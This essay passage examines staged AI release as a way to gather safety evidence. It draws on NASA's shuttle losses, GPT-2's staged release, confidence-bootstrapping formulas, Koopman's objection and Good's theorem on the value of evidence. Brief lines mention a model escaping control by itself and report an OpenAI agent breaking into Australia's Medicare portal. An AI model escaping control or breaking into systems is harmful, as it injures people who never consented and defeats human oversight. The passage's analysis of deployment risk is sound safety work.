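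By the rule of three, 111 missions without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of 2.7%, or about one in 37, on the chance of a disaster per mission. The evidence about foam strikes, the most relevant danger, was weaker. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches. If those seven strikes were independent and equally dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster from the next one would be 35%.

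The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" at NASA, which tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification. At least at first, this was acceptance in roughly Cohen's sense, since managers had to assume something about foam to keep flying. But each mission flown on that assumption seems to have made it feel more like an established fact.

These warnings are easier to recognise after an accident. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle on which many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Because anomalies were normal, foam strikes and the damage to Challenger's seals looked less alarming at the time than they did later. This makes the engineers' and managers' decisions more understandable, but it also means that NASA could not count on people to notice which anomalies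 were dangerous. NASA needed a way to judge them that did not depend on whether the last flight had landed safely.

Organisations can get better at learning from near misses. According to BYU News, Peter Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses more fully, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the projects. Columbia flew at a time when NASA reported few near misses.

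## Staged release as a way to gather evidence

A developer can learn a great deal about a system from what happens after release, though it learns nothing from its own decision to release it. In a staged release, the developer extends access in steps and makes each step depend on what it learned from the previous one. If the system turns out to be dangerous, the developer may find out while relatively few people are using it.

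### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI released GPT‑2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs of text, in stages in 2019. The company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abusive posts, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI planned to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones", according to a passage of the report quoted by VentureBeat.

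By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This was weak evidence of safety, because people could run the published models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch them, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It learned more from outside researchers, some of whom had access to the largest version before its release. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave text from the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT‑2 to produce propaganda. Neither finding depended on releasing the largest version to the public, so the stages were useful mainly because they gave researchers time.

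In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse would do so. By then it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT‑2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI. Each additional copy reduced what OpenAI could prevent by cancelling the last stage.

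Starting in June 2020, OpenAI offered newer models through an API that let it observe use and withdraw access. After about two years, it reported that it had learned far more about safety and misuse than it could have from research alone, and that misuse often differed from the forms it had feared most. This is a strong argument for learning by deployment, because developers can't write tests for kinds of misuse they haven't imagined.

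In 2025, OpenAI presented "iterative deployment" as a general principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AI to become world-changing in a single jump, which developers could practise for only by treating current systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT‑2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which could teach people how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting GPT‑2's history. OpenAI had released GPT‑2 in steps, so the episode fits the new principle better than the company's contrast suggests.

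### Sudden changes and irreversible steps

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that releasing models with proper precautions was helpful on balance. He doubted this would last, because he expected sudden changes after which existing safeguards would stop working or no longer match the threats. He thought these changes would probably coincide with more dangerous abilities, since greater ability is one reason safeguards fail.

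Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of bringing a danger that no earlier model had in any form. Over ten models, the chance of at least one such danger is 40%. If the 5% figure is right, the tenth model still has a 5% chance of bringing a new danger after nine harmless releases. Those releases are only weak evidence that the figure is too high, because at 5% there is a 63% chance that nine releases in a row bring no new danger.

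The argument for learning by deployment also assumes that people can recover from mistakes. thezvi thinks a developer can responsibly move faster if it keeps a model on its own servers, where it can switch the model off. But the developer may not be able to keep the model there. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its servers before publishing the weights, the files needed to run the model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. A sufficiently capable model might also escape by itself. Some effects of a release are permanent even if the developer keeps full control. ChatGPT's release set off a surge of investment in language models that OpenAI could not have reversed by withdrawing the product.

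OpenAI accepts part of this. It warned in the same 2025 document that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that it might one day restrict a model to trusted users or release only the tools the model had developed. The remaining dispute is about how to tell when such restrictions are needed. thezvi argues that iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

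### How safe use can justify more use

Bishop and colleagues have calculated how much further use a failure-free record can justify. They call the process "confidence bootstrapping". It differs from Roxanne's circular reasoning about her fuel gauge because an accident would contradict the belief being tested.

Their assessor gives a probability P to the hypothesis that the system never fails in the way that concerns her. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability q on each use. Following conservative Bayesian inference, she assumes whatever value of q is worst for her conclusion. Suppose the system has completed n uses without failure and she wants to allow k times as many more. Let x = (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first n uses. The chance of a failure in the next kn uses is then

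(1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The numerator is the chance that the system is faulty, does not fail in the first n uses, and then fails in the next kn. The denominator is the total chance that the system does not fail in the first n uses.

If P is 0.9 and k is 1, this becomes

0.1(x − x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

which is largest when x is about 0.49, where it equals 2.6%. If x were much smaller, a faulty system would probably have failed already. If x were close to 1, it would fail too rarely to be likely to do so in the next n uses. After 10,000 uses, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 14,000. Before any use, she could say only that the chance of failure was at most 10%. After n failure-free uses, she can say that the chance of failure in the next n is at most 2.6%.

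The same formula gives a limit of 4.9% for three times as many further uses and 6.0% for five times as many. An assessor who accepts a 5% risk at each stage can therefore follow 1,000 failure-free uses with 3,000 more, then 12,000, then 48,000. These risks do not keep adding up, because she was 90% confident from the start that the system would never fail.

The result depends heavily on that starting confidence, since the method, as Bishop and colleagues write, "does not create evidence out of thin air". If her starting confidence were 50%, the limit for the next n uses would be 17% instead of 2.6%. To be 95% confident about a hundred times as much use as she has seen, she would need to have been about 95% confident at the start.

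A period of safe operation supports less future time when a fleet is growing. With k equal to 5, a year of safe operation by a fixed number of cars supports five more years. But if a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so a safe first year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. The problem is much worse for software because its use can grow almost instantly. Suppose 1,000 people test a model every day for 30 days without a failure, and this justifies three times as much further use, or 90,000 user-days. If the developer then releases the model to 100 million daily users, they will reach that limit in about 78 seconds.

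The calculation also requires that the system and the way people use it stay the same, and a single failure destroys the assessor's confidence. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, throughout their working lives, but suits cars on public roads only in the early phase. Few people could justify 90% confidence that a language model never fails in some common way, though such confidence might be reasonable for a narrow kind of harm that a simple external restriction prevents.

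### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that using staged release to gather evidence of safety exposes other road users to undue risk. He thinks the same problem applies to releasing software updates in phases and to relying on arguments that a system is "probably perfect".

In the example, the assessor has no record during the first stage, so the only limit she can put on the risk is her 10% doubt. If the stage passes safely, she can lower that limit for the next one, but that doesn't justify the risk people have already faced. If the stage ends in a death, the company will stop, but too late to save the victim.

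Koopman proposes basing confidence on the safety case instead of on the amount of testing. Bishop and colleagues describe related work in which Koopman and others propose continually updating the safety case with evidence from operation, including accidents and near misses. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car detects every pedestrian at least 50 metres away. If the car detects one at only 20 metres but stops in time, an assessor who counts accidents will record another success, while one who checks the safety case will see that an assumption was false and may suspend the trial.

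*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* defends trials of self-driving cars on public roads. It recommends learning everything possible from simulators, test tracks and supervised driving, then removing the safety drivers and tracking incidents carefully. The company withdraws the cars if the incident rate suggests that they will miss their safety goal, and does so very quickly if the rate is far too high. This limits how many people unsafe cars can hurt, but a company that waits for accidents before withdrawing the cars still relies on some people getting hurt.

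The two sides partly agree. Bishop and colleagues accept that nobody can show very low accident rates before extensive use, and they treat the source of the assessor's starting confidence as a separate problem, which Koopman's proposal is largely an attempt to solve. The two sides disagree about whether a probability such as 90% can justify putting the public at risk, and whether the absence of accidents is enough to justify the next expansion. A detailed safety case that supported the 90% would remove much of the disagreement, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) calls who decides, and on what data, the most important ethical issue in deployment.

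Developers can build a stronger safety case based on limits to what a language model can access than on its dispositions, which is a reason to start with those limits in place and relax them later.

### Why more evidence is not always worth having

One argument for a trial release is that more information can't hurt. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967, although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated him. Good showed that if an observation is free, making it before a decision never lowers a rational person's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. She can still choose whatever she would have chosen without the observation, and she can choose something else if the observation gives her reason to, so she does at least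 as well on average.

Suppose a release is worth 10 if a system is safe and −100 if it is unsafe, and the developer thinks the system is 90% likely to be safe. A test would catch 80% of unsafe systems and never reject a safe one. The table compares this test with trial releases that give the same information but let an unsafe system do some or all of that harm in the process.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
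|---|---|---|
| Never release | | 0 |
| Release at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Free test first | 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 | 7 |
| Trial in which failure does a tenth of the harm | 7 − 0.08 × 10 | 6.2 |
| Trial in which failure does all the harm | 7 − 0.08 × 100 | −1 |

A small trial is worth almost as much as a harmless test. A trial that does as much harm as a full release is no better than releasing the system at once, because the developer discovers the danger only by causing the loss it wanted to avoid. The same is true if the developer cannot reverse the trial, for example because the weights leak. It may then learn that the system is dangerous, but too late to change its decision.

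Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that "free" in Good's theorem means without any kind of cost, including lost time and opportunities. The observation must also not influence the events that determine which choice is best. A trial release can break this condition too, since attackers may use it to practise. Wheeler argues that the supposed exceptions to Good's principle all involve a hidden cost of learning, which people should weigh against the benefit of a better choice.

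Some philosophers think the theorem can fail even without such costs. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that a system's chance of being safe is between 50% and 90%. Many people have imprecise beliefs about catastrophic risk. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, she can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she will bet on "even" and lose. Looking leads her to the wrong bet at every position. The example depends on a disputed account of what she learns from looking, but it shows that Good's theorem is less obvious than it seems.

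Developers should therefore first gather as much evidence as they can with methods that take fewer resources than deployment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying known failures, then running simulations, then attacking the system in a sandbox. The next step is "shadow mode", in which an agent receives real tasks but can't change anything. The developer would let the agent act only after these steps, for a small share of users and with a fast way to restore the old version. Shadow mode is close to Good's free observation, but it can't show how people would respond to what the agent does.

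### Consent and reversibility

An expected value also leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society whenever people have too little experience to judge its risks and benefits. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma that by the time people know a new technology's effects, it may be too well established to change. He proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and using the results to improve it.

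In medical experiments, researchers normally need the informed consent of each participant. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed applying this rule to new technology, but van de Poel sees several problems. It may be impossible to identify everyone who might be affected. If everyone had to agree, one person could block a technology that would greatly benefit everyone else. And when the risks are unknown, nobody can give people the information they would need to consent. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group representing those at risk could consent for them, but did not make clear whether the group would have to be unanimous.

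Van de Poel instead derives a longer list of conditions from the medical ethics principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and treating people fairly. The experiment should be the only reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The people in charge should contain the risks, expand the experiment gradually and be able and willing to stop it. They should inform the people affected, who should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Any harm should be reversible or, if that is impossible, the victims should receive compensation.

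Deployments of AI systems often meet these conditions for users but not for other people. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. The Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into had not consented and had no way to withdraw. OpenAI could switch the agent off, but that did not undo the break-in. Before starting a trial, a developer therefore has to ask whether it can both end the trial and undo the possible harm.

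### What makes a staged release informative

A cautious release may still provide little evidence. It counts as a test only if the developer states a claim and sets a threshold beforehand, because otherwise almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards.

Suppose a developer claims that a model fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. It plans a stage of 20,000 uses and promises to stop at the seventh recorded failure. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the developer can expect two failures, and the chance of reaching seven is less than 1 in 200. If the rate is one in 1,000, it can expect 20, and the model has a 0.03% chance of completing the stage. Completing the stage is therefore about 3,900 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. The stopping rule also limits the harm, since a model with the higher rate would reach its seventh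 failure after about 7,000 uses on average.

This works only if the developer knows its detection rate. If it notices half of all failures, the worse model has a 13% chance of completing the stage, and the factor falls to about 8. The developer also has to keep the same version throughout. If it has to repair a dangerous fault at once, the repaired model should start the stage again.

With a comparison group, a developer can tell whether the new system caused the failures. Creating one by randomly withholding a safeguard can be dangerous, but a staged release offers an easier way. If the developer can't admit everyone at once anyway, it can choose the first users at random from those who want access and compare them with those still waiting. This is somewhat less safe, because the random selection may include people the developer would have kept out.

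Finally, someone other than the developer should judge the result. The table applies all six conditions to two releases that OpenAI has presented as examples of learning from deployment.

| Condition | GPT‑2, 2019 | Long-horizon model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold fixed beforehand | No threshold; unspecified findings could change the plan | None reported |
| Frozen version | No, each stage added a larger model | No, OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards |
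| Comparison group | Surveys compared versions, but not their misuse | Only informal comparisons with earlier models |
| Known detection rate | No | Partly, from replaying a small set of known failures |
| Stopping rule | Only a general warning that plans could change | OpenAI paused access but reported no rule set beforehand |
| Outside judge | Outsiders did research, but OpenAI decided | None reported |

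OpenAI found serious faults in the long-horizon model while access was limited, and it stopped to fix them. So a release can be a good way to find problems, even if it provides little evidence about whether any remain.

Other recent releases meet different conditions. For GPT‑5.4, OpenAI registered numerical forecasts beforehand and had the previous model for comparison, but no outsider judged the result. Waymo has a comparison group and lets outsiders check its crash reports, but it probably did not keep one software version throughout. For Astra, OpenAI gave no rate in its claim about severe harm, so nobody can say how much harm would contradict it. The first stage was planned to last only days, and OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 about two months later, which probably shortened the original model's record in wide use.

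The condition that developers meet least often is having an outside judge. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and the board could choose kinds of users whom the developer might overlook. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks require companies to explain why they went ahead with a deployment. Outsiders can check the explanation, but the company still makes the decision. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, also left the final decision inside the company, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to tell the company's board and a supervisory trust before going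 ahead, but did not need their approval.
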